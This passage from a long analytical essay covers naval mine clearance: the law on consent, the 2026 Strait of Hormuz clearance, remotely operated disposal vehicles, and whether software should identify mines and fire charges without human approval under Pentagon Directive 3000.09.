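Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before the people who laid them or the Albanian authorities could remove them. It also claimed a right of self-protection. The court rejected both arguments and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. It did so even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions, and it treated Albania's failure to act after them as an extenuating circumstance. The court imposed no penalty on Britain beyond declaring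 that it had broken the law.

The British wanted the mines in 1946 for much the same reason as in 1984, to find out what they were and who had laid them. In 1984, unlike in 1946, they had the coastal state's consent to clear mines. Gavinton's mine lay in Egyptian territorial waters, and Egypt had asked for help with clearance, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 29 October 1984 vol 65 c850W* (1984). A request to clear mines does not obviously include permission to take one home and study it, so it would be sensible to settle this before the ships arrive.

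The judgment is less directly relevant to the Fehmarn Belt, where the mines lay in Germany's exclusive economic zone. In this zone, which lies beyond territorial waters, a coastal state has rights over resources and environmental protection but not full sovereignty. NATO was also working with Germany, so the dispute was about which German authorities should have had a say. A foreign commander who has a government's permission may assume that the government has consulted its own experts.

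### What planners can settle beforehand

The operator's screen shows none of these considerations, but planners can turn some of them into rules before a vehicle enters the water.

| Consideration | What planners can fix in advance | What someone has to judge on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence value | Ask before destroying any type that is not on a shared list | Whether this object is on the list, and whether it is worth the risk to a diver |
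| Wildlife | Closed areas and seasons, bubble curtains | Whether animals are nearby now |
| Cables, pipelines and wrecks | Minimum distances from charted positions | What to do about an uncharted wreck, or a dangerous mine inside the limit |
| Consent | Where the coastal state allows clearance and whether it allows recovery | Whether the permission still holds if circumstances change |

Consent is the easiest consideration to turn into a rule, because it depends mostly on where the mine is and what has been agreed. Protected areas are also marked on the chart. In the Fehmarn Belt, planners could have made the main decision in an office, with a biologist present, well before the first detonation. An operator looking at a mine through a camera is badly placed to consider porpoises a few kilometres away.

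The intelligence rule is harder to apply because the operator has to recognize that a mine is unfamiliar. In 1984 nobody could tell from the pictures what the object was. A useful rule would therefore also have to cover unclear pictures, and require the crew to hold fire when an object looks recent and nobody can identify it. In water like the channel to Umm Qasr, where British crews attacked contacts they could not see, such a rule would have stopped the clearance altogether.

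Rules can also conflict. A mine of an unknown type might lie near a pipeline, in a lane that relief ships need the next morning. The intelligence staff would want it intact, the pipeline's owner would want it moved, and the commander would want it destroyed. Planners can decide in advance who makes the final decision, but that decision depends on how urgently the ships have to pass and on whether a diver is available and willing to go. In 1984 the British had more time. Four weeks had passed since the last known explosion when Gavinton found her mine, and they could spend several days on a single object.

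## The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 the U.S. Navy cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz while Iran was still attacking ships there. Disposal vehicles are meant to keep divers away from mines, but American commanders give divers most of the credit for the clearance. The strait is the only sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil and gas went through it before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. No public account describes what happened to a single mine there from detection to destruction, as Chief Petty Officer Preston's account does for a mine off Kuwait in 1991.

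### From March to the August announcement

Reports that Iran had begun laying mines appeared in March, but Military Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a briefing there was "no clear evidence" of any in the strait. Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, dates the laying to early April, along the main commercial routes. Either Iran started with a few mines or the March reports were premature. On 9 April, Iran warned ships of mines and recommended another route.

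Two days later U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a mine clearance mission. Its *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes two destroyers "setting conditions" by passing through the strait. Destroyers do not hunt mines, so this was preparation at most. CENTCOM said underwater drones would follow. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported from ship-tracking data that two of the old wooden-hulled minehunters had left Singapore the day before the announcement, heading towards the Middle East.

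On 12 May Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told Congress that plenty of mine-clearing equipment had reached the region, but that full-scale clearance was possible only in "an uncontested environment" (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for ‘uncontested environment’ to clear mines*). Small teams were probably already at work, since the Financial Times later described a secret four-month operation that ended in August.

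Over the summer, Iran promised in a memorandum with the United States to remove the mines, but the deal collapsed and the mines stayed, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). On 25 August, President Trump announced that all mines in the strait's international waters had been "removed and/or detonated". On 28 August, Admiral Bradley Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, made the narrower claim that the international shipping lanes were clear.

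### What the Financial Times reported

The fullest account of the method comes from the Financial Times, which on 6 September cited people familiar with the operation. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) retells its report that uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they detected a suspected mine, a few divers could go to it in an inflatable boat, attach an explosive charge and detonate it. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. The teams worked mostly at night. The United States has reported no casualties.

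The word "could" leaves open how often each method was used. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain with long experience in the Gulf, gave the clearest description of the diver's task. He said that a diver would have to approach the mine, attach a charge and destroy it, according to Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026). He was describing the usual procedure, and nothing suggests that he took part. Cooper confirmed that Navy divers and SEALs, the Navy's commandos, cleared the lanes. They presumably followed this procedure, but no official has said so.

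Axios gives a different account of the last step. Two American officials told it that Navy underwater drones had located more than 100 suspected mines in the main lane, and that the military had contracted private companies to remove or detonate them. Cooper did not mention contractors, nor does the Financial Times account, as other outlets retell it. The companies may have worked alongside the divers or supplied only part of the equipment. If their employees destroyed mines, someone in the military presumably had to approve each detonation or give the companies rules for it, but neither the officials nor CENTCOM has explained which.

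### Whether anyone fired SeaFox or Archerfish

No official statement or published report establishes that anyone fired SeaFox, Archerfish or another expendable neutralizer at a mine in the strait. The names appear in coverage of what the Navy could use. Military Times listed Archerfish among the American options in March, and Defense News' *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz* also named it. In September, Bryan Clark, a mine warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Financial Times that SeaFox and Archerfish could clear mines.

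| Who is speaking | What they say about destroying the mines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper, on the record | Divers, SEALs and air power cleared the lanes | Whether air power included Archerfish |
| Unnamed officials, in Axios | Private companies removed or detonated the mines | Which companies, and with what equipment |
| People familiar with the operation, in the Financial Times | Divers could attach charges, and robotic craft could also destroy mines | How many mines each destroyed |
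| Clark, in the Financial Times | SeaFox and Archerfish can do the work | Whether the Navy used either |

OKDIARIO's *Confirmado* (2026), a Spanish retelling, adds that the Pentagon has not confirmed which systems it used.

"Air power" is the only official phrase that might include Archerfish, since a Navy helicopter launches it. Slayton reports that the aircraft came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. Most of them were more likely protecting the divers or attacking Iranian minelayers than launching Archerfish.

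The ships' locations also make it less likely that Archerfish was used, but they don't rule it out. Israel Hayom reports that the Navy's three Gulf-based mine countermeasures ships had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June. These must be the three littoral combat ships from Bahrain. In March, one was already in the Indian Ocean and the other two were in Malaysia. But their helicopters can fly from other ships, and Hamblet thought that some missions might have started from USS Miguel Keith, a large floating base in the region. The two old minehunters from Japan could have brought SeaFox, but there is no public record of them taking part in the clearance.

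Expendable vehicles probably played a small part, if any. The Navy had spent years defending Archerfish against criticism from the Pentagon's testers and would have had good reason to publicize a success in combat. But it may also have kept silent because Iran was still trying to lay mines and it did not want to reveal how it finds and destroys them.

### Divers instead of vehicles

No official has explained why the Navy relied on divers. The most likely reason is that the strait was still under attack. Clark told the Financial Times that mine-clearing forces are vulnerable because the work is slow and their boats and helicopters lack defences. An inflatable boat at night is much harder to find than a helicopter hovering to operate Archerfish, and losing it would cost the Navy less.

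This explains the use of small boats better than the use of divers, since a crew can also launch SeaFox from an inflatable boat. The Navy may have had too few vehicles nearby, or may have trusted divers more because Archerfish had done poorly in tests.

A diver can also recover a mine. Specialists told Defense News that navies sometimes use divers to gather intelligence, as the British did in the Gulf of Suez in 1984. Trump's phrase "removed and/or detonated" may mean that the Americans brought some mines up intact, or it may just be loose wording.

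Using a diver instead of a disposal vehicle changes who identifies the mine. A diver can examine it from all sides, and even by touch, whereas a vehicle's operator depends on its camera and sonar. But a diver at night sees only what a lamp shows, and works under time pressure next to the explosive. Once the charge is in place, the diver has to get clear before anyone fires it, so the team has time to reconsider. In Hormuz, nobody outside the operation knows who made the final decision to fire, or whether a commander elsewhere had to approve each shot.

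### A British vehicle that nails the charge to the mine

The Royal Navy prepared to do the same work by remote control. Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands one of its diving squadrons, said that using remote means whenever possible is a fundamental principle of bomb disposal. The equipment, made by the American company VideoRay, consists of a small underwater vehicle called Defender, an attachment called Viper that nails a demolition charge to the mine, and a firing system called Tornado (Royal Navy, 2026). The navy put two sets aboard RFA Lyme Bay, a support ship converted to carry uncrewed minehunting equipment.

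In the procedure Baird Maritime describes, the operator works from a rugged laptop in a small boat or in a compartment aboard ship. The vehicle can travel to given coordinates by itself, or the operator can steer it. It sends back video and sonar throughout the approach, and its software helps it hold position. The operator manoeuvres it against the mine and drives the nail in. The vehicle then backs away, unreeling a firing cable, and waits at a safe distance until the operator fires. The shaped charge is supposed to cut through more than a metre of steel. Afterwards the crew hauls the vehicle back for the next mission.

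Like the PAP 104, this vehicle leaves a charge and survives, so the operator can ask for another opinion after attaching the charge and before firing it. As with the PAP, the operator probably fires without a current picture of the mine, but a charge nailed to the mine is unlikely to have shifted.

If the crew decides not to fire, or the firing cable breaks, a live charge is left at a live mine, as with the PAP. The force of the nail going in might also set off a sensitive mine, which would destroy the vehicle without any order to detonate. If the operator's boat is far enough away, only equipment would be lost.

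The Royal Navy considers the system particularly suitable for buoyant mines just below the surface. The U.S. Navy wants Barracuda to attack the same kind of mine first.

The British do not appear to have used their new mine-hunting drone in Hormuz. Their divers took accelerated training on it shortly before it went to sea, according to Schuler (2026) in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*. Lyme Bay had reached the Middle East by 24 June, but the British-French mission the ship was to join depended on a political agreement. In July, a Royal Navy (2026) article still referred to clearing the route "if called upon". The National's *French warships 'ready to go now' for Gulf deployment, says admiral* (2026) reported that the French were also ready and waiting in October.

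Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* reported on 26 October that the mission would proceed only after the fighting had ended. It also said, citing an answer in Parliament, that Britain has an autonomous minehunting capability "already working in the region", which most likely means the equipment was there and in working order. Ukrainian forces already use the VideoRay system, but the British coverage gives no details of what they have done with it.

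### Mines by rocket and by drone

On 30 August, after the American announcement that month, U.S. forces struck launchers on Larak Island, in the strait. The U.S. military said the launchers were being prepared to fire rockets carrying mines. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea Mines*, warned that Iran could use such rockets to mine the southern route near Oman from a distance. Aircraft can see a crew laying mines from a boat, because the boat has to enter the lane. Rockets give much less warning, and those clearing the lane afterwards may not know where the mines fell.

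On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that CENTCOM said was trying to lay mines. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the boat had not yet laid any. CENTCOM said that the main routes were still clear and that more than 4,000 commercial ships had passed through under American protection in recent months. Iran had claimed a few days earlier that two tankers had struck mines. The United States destroyed a second mine-laying boat on 3 December, and the next day Iran claimed that three more tankers had struck mines. *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026) found no independent confirmation of Iran's claims.

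Iran wants ships to use the route it controls, so it benefits from rumours of mines elsewhere. The United States wants shipowners to trust the lanes it has cleared. Maritime authorities have recorded several attacks by unidentified projectiles, so a fire aboard a tanker does not by itself indicate a mine. It is also possible that the lanes were clear in August but are not now.

Every new attempt means more work for the people who judge sonar contacts. If the Americans kept a good chart of what they found over the summer, they can compare it with a new search and focus on new objects. That would save much time, but a mine dismissed by mistake in the summer would then look like a known, harmless object.

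### Eighty mines and one confirmed sighting

In June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, said about 80 mines lay in the main shipping lanes. According to the Financial Times, the only confirmed sighting was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Analysts told the newspaper that satellite images showed no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims, and maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes.

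These facts do not contradict each other. Mines lie under water, and a satellite could at best photograph someone laying them. The lack of confirmed strikes is weak evidence against mines during the months when ships were avoiding the main lanes. It is stronger evidence for the period since then, which has seen 4,000 protected passages, although many of those ships took the southern route and a mine with a ship counter could have stayed inactive while some of them passed. The figure of 80 may well be right, but the published accounts do not give its source, and it could rest partly on what Iran had said.

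Other figures are no more certain. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) reports that allied governments privately estimated 80 to 150 mines and doubted that the Americans had cleared them all. A person familiar with the American position called those numbers outdated but gave no newer ones. Cooper gave no total for the mines his forces had removed. In May he had told Congress that air strikes had eliminated more than 90 percent of Iran's stock of over 8,000 mines. If so, Iran would still have had up to about 800, many times any estimate of the number it laid in the strait.

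The closest thing to a record of the clearance is the officials' count of more than 100 objects, reported by Axios, but it counts suspected mines. Judging the people who identified them depends heavily on how many were real. In the Red Sea in 1984, the Italians judged every contact they investigated to be harmless. The sonar operators in Hormuz did remarkably well if most of the objects were mines, but if most were drums and rocks, the teams may have spent much of their four months ruling things out, and the divers took risks for harmless objects.

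Whether the lanes are clear also depends on whether any of the dismissed contacts were mines. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which the U.S. Navy leads, was still warning ships of drifting or unsurveyed mines, according to RMF24's *Pływali nocami tuż pod nosem wroga. Tajna operacja komandosów w cieśninie Ormuz*. The warning may have been a routine precaution that nobody had yet withdrawn. Without the search records, an outsider cannot tell whether the Navy examined the doubtful contacts or judged them from sonar images alone.

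A navy magazine published HMS Brocklesby's table of mines destroyed by vehicle and by diver only weeks after the work, but the war with Iraq was over by then. The Americans may have to clear the same lanes in Hormuz more than once, so they have less reason to publish similar figures.

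## Proposals to let software identify the mine and fire the charge

Software in disposal vehicles already steers, holds position and helps sort sonar contacts. Some manufacturers and research offices want it to do more, and a few have described vehicles that would destroy a mine without human authorization. They often call such systems "autonomous" without specifying what the software would decide. Corman and Lavernhe (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte ?*, consider it more apt to speak of autonomy in a weapon system than of an autonomous weapon system. For mine disposal, that means asking whether a person or software judges the object, orders its destruction, places the charge and removes a contact from the list.

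### Archerfish "in waves"

Ball (2020) reported in *US Navy Orders Archerfish Mine Neutralisers* that BAE Systems was developing automatic target recognition for Archerfish. The software would let several vehicles work at once, "enabling mines to be neutralised in waves". At present the helicopter's launcher releases vehicles one at a time, and an operator steers each to its object.

BAE did not say whether a person would still approve every shot. If the software only guided four vehicles to four objects and kept their cameras on them, one operator could look at the pictures in turn and approve or refuse each shot. Software would then take over only the placing of the charge, which would be enough for BAE to send vehicles in waves. If the software also identified the objects and fired, it would make all four decisions, because it would have to skip any object it judged harmless.

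Attacking in waves also makes it harder to decide when to destroy each mine. One large mine exploding could break the fibres of vehicles waiting nearby or throw them off their targets, so someone has to set the order and spacing of the attacks.

Ball also mentions a planned fuse that would let crews recover and reuse an Archerfish. This may matter as much to the operator as the recognition software, because a crew that can get its vehicle back loses little by deciding not to fire.

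### One outing from search to explosion

Raytheon calls its proposal "single sortie detect-to-engage", meaning that the equipment finds and destroys a mine in the same outing. The idea predates Barracuda. The Office of Naval Research's 2012 call for proposals, *USV Payloads for Single Sortie Detect to Engage (SS-DTE) Mine Counter Measures*, asked for an uncrewed boat that could do this in shallow water, with whatever automation the task required. The published summary does not mention operator approval.

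*Raytheon mine clearance package moves ahead with AQS-20C sonar, Barracuda effector* (Wasserbly 2019) quotes Raytheon as saying that its towed sonar's recognition software and optical sensor together provide the identification needed for "a true autonomous, single sortie detect-to-engage mission". On this description, software would identify the mine before Barracuda left the boat.

The Navy kept a person in Barracuda's attack sequence, but accounts differ on when that person decides. In Defense News' *The US Navy just had a major breakthrough with autonomous weapons* (2019), an operator authorizes the attack before Barracuda leaves the boat, finds the mine again and destroys it by itself. In the U.S. Navy's July 2025 description, the vehicle finds the object first and the operator then directs the object's destruction. Military Embedded Systems' *Mine neutralization system Barracuda showcased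 by Raytheon at Sea-Air-Space* (2025) gives the same order as the Navy, and adds that the vehicle moves into position and fires once the mine has been confirmed.

If the operator approves before launch, the software alone determines whether the object it finds is the approved one. Where drums litter the seabed, this amounts to identifying the mine. A navy could truthfully say that a human had authorized the attack, although nobody had seen the object that the charge destroyed. The later descriptions probably reflect the Navy's plans better, and Defense News may have compressed the steps. But a rule that requires only an operator's authorization would allow either sequence.

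Osborn reported in 2020 that the Navy's program manager and a Raytheon director thought the technology existed for the sonar and Barracuda to work with complete autonomy, and that a human was in the loop because doctrine required it. This was optimistic, since Barracuda had not yet passed its critical design review, and five years later Raytheon was still collecting mine shapes. The manager and director probably meant that the equipment could run through the steps without a person, which falls far short of identifying mines reliably.

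Seapower's remark that the operator confirms the mine "for now" is a weaker indication. It appears in an article based on an interview with Dan Seamans, Raytheon's director for mine warfare, but the magazine does not attribute the words to him. The Navy has not announced a plan to remove the operator. Doing so would be technically easy, though, because the approval reaches Barracuda as a short command, and a software update could let the vehicle proceed without one.

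### European vehicles that keep a pilot

Britain and France are buying a system that Defence Industry Europe's *OCCAR reports successful sea mine neutralisation trial using Saab's autonomous technology* calls the world's first fully autonomous mine countermeasure system. But a pilot controls the part that destroys the mine, a tethered vehicle made by the Swedish company Saab that works from an uncrewed boat and carries up to three charges.

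Saab's *MuMNS* describes a vehicle that travels to a given position automatically or under manual control, though the pilot always flies the final approach by hand. The crew uses the camera to identify the object, and if it is a mine, the pilot attaches a charge and backs the vehicle away. The crew can abort at any time until the charge is attached. A timer later releases a float to the surface, and a coded radio signal sets off one charge or several together. Software takes over none of the four decisions, unless it has already dismissed other contacts in the sonar search that found this one.

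Scott reports in *MMCM neutraliser completes first live firing from ROV* that the first successful firing took place in a Swedish lake. The Royal Navy had received two of its four systems for evaluation by April 2026, according to Sauer (2026) in *Saab details Double Eagle unmanned MCM family*. The vehicle shows that a navy can attack several mines in one trip without automatic identification. It also avoids the expense of destroying a vehicle with every mine, a drawback of one-shot types that Saab points out in *A solution for safer seas*.

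Belgium and the Netherlands chose a one-shot vehicle, the K-Ster C from the French company Exail, and a separate reusable vehicle for identification. European Security & Defence (2022) wrote that identification and neutralization were to take place "without human intervention in situ", meaning that nobody will be at the mine. According to the same article, crews are expected to work from a safe distance. Navy Leaders' *Belgian Navy Gets Mobile Command Centre For Mine Countermeasures* (2026) describes the ships as designed for "fully autonomous remote" operations, which again blurs the difference between working remotely and working without human control.

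Exail, the maker, claims much less. Its *K-Ster C* lists automatic transit, stabilization and hovering as aids to the pilot, with safety interlocks that stay on until the final firing. Naval Technology's *K-STER C Mine Disposal Vehicle* adds that a dedicated link near the main console secures the firing sequence. Janes calls the vehicles remotely operated and reports that Exail is to deliver several hundred of them. Army Recognition's *Belgium's new M940 Oostende minehunter leads Europe's unmanned mine warfare* (2025) describes people supervising the whole operation from consoles in a mission room aboard the first ship, the Oostende.

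Software on these ships may nevertheless increasingly determine which objects a pilot sees, even if no one proposes to take control of the K-Ster away from the pilot. Hock (2025), in *Le renouvellement de notre capacité de lutte contre les mines*, writes that the crews' training now includes supervising artificial intelligence algorithms. The two navies will add new technology in successive blocks, particularly software autonomy and automated processing of sonar data, the stage at which crews dismiss most contacts.

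### Proposals from research programmes

The plainest proposal for removing the operator is also one of the oldest. Navy SBIR's *Automated Mine Neutralization Vehicle* (2005) is the abstract of a funding proposal in which Nekton Research, a small American company, offered the U.S. Navy an expendable vehicle "capable of autonomously neutralizing" mines in mid-water or lying exposed on the seabed. It mentions cheap guidance and precise homing but no operator, though the company may have meant to include one, since this is only an abstract.

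The Office of Naval Research later gave RE2 Robotics of Pittsburgh $9.5 million for a robot that would use computer vision to place charges on mines. In an announcement carried by Seapower, the company promised "precise, autonomous, and clandestine neutralization". Software would place the charge. The announcement's wording could also mean that software would identify the mine and fire the charge, but attaching a charge and firing it are separate steps.

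The Office of Naval Research's *Neutralization In Challenging Environments Using Lethal Effects (NICELE)* (2024) calls for a more cautious approach, "supervised autonomy", in which software locates the target so that the vehicle can manoeuvre around it. This would reduce the work of an operator who may be beyond the horizon. The vehicle should also find the mine's battery and fuse, which would help a crew disable the mine without detonating it. The naval force would still choose when and how to neutralize the mine, so only the placing of the charge clearly moves to software.

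### Two hundred contacts

The value of having a person approve each shot depends on which mistakes the software makes. Suppose a search leaves 200 contacts, of which 10 are mines. A vehicle visits all 200, and its software correctly identifies 95 percent of the mines but mistakes 5 percent of the harmless objects for mines.

If software correctly classifies 95 percent of mines and 95 percent of harmless objects, then in a lane with 10 mines and 190 harmless objects it would flag an average of 19 objects, half of them harmless. It would dismiss the other 181, including an average of 0.5 mines. If its errors are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of finding all ten mines, so about four clearances in ten would leave at least one mine in the lane.

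The table compares four ways of dividing the work, on the generous assumption that the person makes no mistakes and every charge works.

| Arrangement | Objects a person judges | Charges fired at harmless objects | Mines left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires and dismisses alone | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| A person approves each shot, software dismisses | 19 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Software fires, a person checks each dismissal | 181 | 9.5 | 0 |
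| A person judges everything | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Having an operator approve each shot saves nine or ten charges here but does nothing about the missed mine. If the operator instead checked the contacts the software dismissed, they would find the missed mine, but the software would still waste those charges. Nobody seems to have proposed this, although it would protect ships better in an open shipping lane.

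If software mistakenly fires at a drum, the crew can find the wreckage and correct the program, but if it dismisses a mine, the first sign of the error may be a damaged ship. Automatic firing can also lead to a mine being wrongly dismissed, because someone or something has to cross the object off the list afterwards. If the shaped charge struck at a bad angle and the software recorded a success, a live mine would be marked as destroyed.

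Approval does help indirectly with missed mines, because a false alarm then takes a person's time instead of a charge. Suppose engineers set the same software more cautiously, so that it flags 99 percent of mines and 20 percent of harmless objects. It now flags 48 objects and misses a tenth of a mine on average. A person approving each shot would have 29 more pictures to check, while automatic firing would use 28 or 29 more charges, which would cost nearly $3 million at the 2012 price of a SeaFox combat round. A navy that fires automatically will be tempted to choose the setting that misses more mines.

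The results also depend on how many mines there are. If one of the 200 contacts were a mine, the software would flag about 11 objects, and about ten of them would be harmless. Software with this error rate would have fired at about a dozen of the 236 harmless contacts that the Italians investigated in the Red Sea in 1984.

### What automatic firing would save

Stephen Olson, a Navy mine warfare official, complained to an audience in London in 2019 that when he asks commanders how long he has to clear a minefield, they look at their watches instead of getting out a calendar. He praised a test in which a small group of people oversaw several uncrewed systems at once. In the same Defense News article, Bryan Clark estimated that single-sortie clearance would save at least a third of the time and let a navy search more water by buying more vehicles.

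These are good arguments for automating the journey and the search, but much weaker ones for removing human approval, which takes little of the time. Visiting 200 contacts at ten minutes each takes one vehicle 33 hours. If a picture takes 80 seconds to arrive, as it would at the illustrative speed for Barracuda's acoustic link, and the operator studies it for two minutes, the 19 decisions take just over an hour. Five vehicles working side by side would still need almost seven hours for the visits, so one person could handle the decisions for all five.

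Human approval becomes a bottleneck if each operator also has to steer the vehicle, or if the software flags too many objects. Better piloting software would address the first problem and better recognition software the second, without automatic firing. Approval may also delay a helicopter that has to hover while it waits for a decision.

The case for letting software fire the charge is stronger when the link fails after the operator has identified the mine. Software that could finish the attack would avoid wasting a vehicle and leaving a live charge on the seabed. SeaFox has a mode in which it follows a programmed route. Dupont writes that it settles on the seabed if the program is interrupted, whereas a larger Belgian sonar vehicle surfaces. He attributes the difference to SeaFox's lower price and the explosive it carries.

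One compromise keeps the person's judgment by letting an operator who has identified the mine approve firing for the next few minutes, provided the vehicle tracks the object without a break. If the link then failed, the vehicle could still fire, but the operator could no longer cancel, which would be a serious drawback if a fishing boat or a diver came near. The compromise does not help when the link fails before anyone has seen the object, because the software would then have to identify it alone. But waiting instead usually takes only another vehicle and some more time.

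Supporters also argue that automation keeps crews out of danger. In Hormuz the boats and divers worked within range of Iranian attack, and shorter missions would have exposed them less. But the person who approves the shot does not need to be there. Dupont wanted people out of the minefield but still in the loop, though he admitted that keeping them in the loop was open to debate. An uncrewed boat that launches Barracuda meets both aims as long as its radio works. The argument for automatic firing would be much stronger if Iran or another enemy jammed the radio, which is likely when mines are cleared under attack.

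Human operators are imperfect judges too. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024) compares the pilot's usual camera view to looking through a soda straw. It gives little sense of depth or of what lies to the side. In murky water, the vehicle's own lights reflect off floating particles and dazzle the camera, which would hamper identification by software as well. Pilots also get tired and overloaded. Automating the steering would reduce their workload and leave them more attention for identifying the mine.

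### What the software would not know

An enemy will try to deceive the recognition software. Hock notes that minelayers often mix decoys and dummy mines with real ones. A vehicle that fires at everything with the right shape can waste its charges on these cheap imitations. A person may also be deceived, but can notice something suspicious, such as forty identical objects in a neat row, then stop the attack and ask for a diver.

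Software that compares objects with stored shapes has no stored shape for a new type of mine. The British could not identify the Gulf of Suez mine from their pictures either, but its clean surface suggested that it was recent. An engineer could write a similar rule that makes the software call a person whenever an object is clean and matches no stored shape, but the engineer would have to think of that rule in advance.

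Correctly identifying a mine leaves open whether to destroy it now, but planners can put much of that decision into the vehicle's instructions by allowing automatic firing only inside a marked area, away from charted cables, wrecks and protected waters. The case for automatic firing is strongest in such an area. BAE says Archerfish crews normally destroy harmless minelike objects anyway, so a mistaken shot there would not be entirely wasted. An uncharted wreck or a passing boat remains a risk, and either may be outside the vehicle's narrow view.

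### What anyone has measured at close range

The published evidence does not yet show how well software can tell a mine from a drum at the distance where a disposal vehicle would fire. BAE has given no success rate for its Archerfish software, and Raytheon has given none for Barracuda's. Dupont's figure of 99 percent is for detection in sonar images from a search. Identification should be easier at close range, because the object fills more of the picture and the vehicle can circle it, but the water may be too murky for the camera.

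The 2025 results concern skills other than identifying mines. Barracuda's tests showed that it could hold its position on a target by itself, but not that it could tell a mine from an oil drum. Ocean News' *Greensea IQ Demonstrates Autonomous Explosive Ordnance Disposal Mission* describes a demonstration for the U.S. Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Greensea IQ's chief executive said the software would make clearing underwater explosives safer and scalable. Such a demonstration can show that the steps work together, but it gives little evidence of how often they go wrong.

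In a review revised in November 2026, Abdullah and colleagues list adaptive and learned autonomy among the capabilities still at the research stage. They say it needs wider field trials, certification and safe ways of passing control between person and machine. They left out studies of machine perception that did not also involve a human interface, so their review does not show how good recognition software has become. Navies may have better figures that they keep secret. They also don't publish how often their human operators are right, so an outsider cannot say how good the software would have to be to replace them.

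### A test that would justify it

A fair test would give the software and trained operators the same objects and measure how often each mistakes a harmless object for a mine and how often each mistakes a mine for a harmless object. A single accuracy figure would be misleading because, if 10 of 200 contacts were mines, software that called them all harmless would be right 95 percent of the time.

The test would also have to be large. Even if software makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials, statisticians can say only that its error rate is below some limit, usually with 95 percent confidence.

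| To show that the error rate is below | Trials needed, all without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The requirement applies separately to mines and to harmless objects. Raytheon has been building 65 development Barracudas for the Navy's trials, according to Seapower. If the Navy sent all 65 to different harmless objects and the software refused every one, the result would show only that it wrongly accepts fewer than about 4.5 percent of such objects, which is barely better than the software in the example.

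Software identification can be tested without expending a vehicle each time. Crews could collect pictures with reusable inspection vehicles during exercises and ordinary clearances. The software could record its classification of every object while the operator continued to decide without seeing it. This would produce hundreds of comparisons a year at little cost. Such testing would fit well with Hock's plan to introduce software in blocks, with tests between them.

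It is hard to establish whether the crew or the software identified an object correctly. When both call an object a mine, the detonation usually shows whether they were right. When both dismiss an object, nobody normally goes back, so the testers would have to send divers to a random sample of the dismissed objects. They would also have to lay practice mines in positions unknown to the crew and the software's engineers, some half buried, some overgrown and some of types new to the software. Repeated pictures of one drum in clear water would count as one trial.

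The testers should be independent of the program office, given the dispute over which Archerfish data the Navy left out. They should report results separately for murky water, strong currents and cluttered seabeds, because the average reliability of Archerfish did not show differences of this kind.

I expect a navy could justify letting software fire automatically in a marked, empty area before it could justify letting software dismiss contacts as harmless. It might accept software that wastes one charge in twenty, but wrongly dismissing one mine in twenty would be intolerable in a lane that tankers use. Showing an error rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 mines, and a navy is unlikely to lay that many for practice. It could instead have a second sensor or a person check the dismissed contacts, or sweep the lane afterwards. The navy would also have to repeat at least part of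 the test each time engineers retrained the software or an enemy produced a new mine.

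## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Even if tests convinced a navy that software could identify mines and fire at them, rules on autonomous weapons might still prevent their use without human authorization. The United States has had such rules in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 since 2012, and governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years. The directive mentions mines only to exclude them, and the Geneva draft describes autonomous weapons in general terms. The classifications of disposal vehicles below are therefore interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings, and a Pentagon lawyer might interpret them differently.

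### How the directive divides weapons

The latest published version is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a person supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

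A specific target group has to be one discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and not a type of target. An operator who orders an attack on twelve charted objects has arguably selected a specific group, but one who orders an attack on every Manta mine in the area has not.

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define this phrase in its glossary or require a person to approve each shot. Officials who review an autonomous weapon check that people can exercise judgment both in planning its use and in using it. A decision before launch about the area, time and type of mine could therefore count as human judgment over the use of force.

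The main practical difference is that most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, while semi-autonomous weapons do not. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve it before it enters service. The directive's rules on design and testing apply to both kinds of weapon.

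### Archerfish and the exclusion for wire-guided weapons

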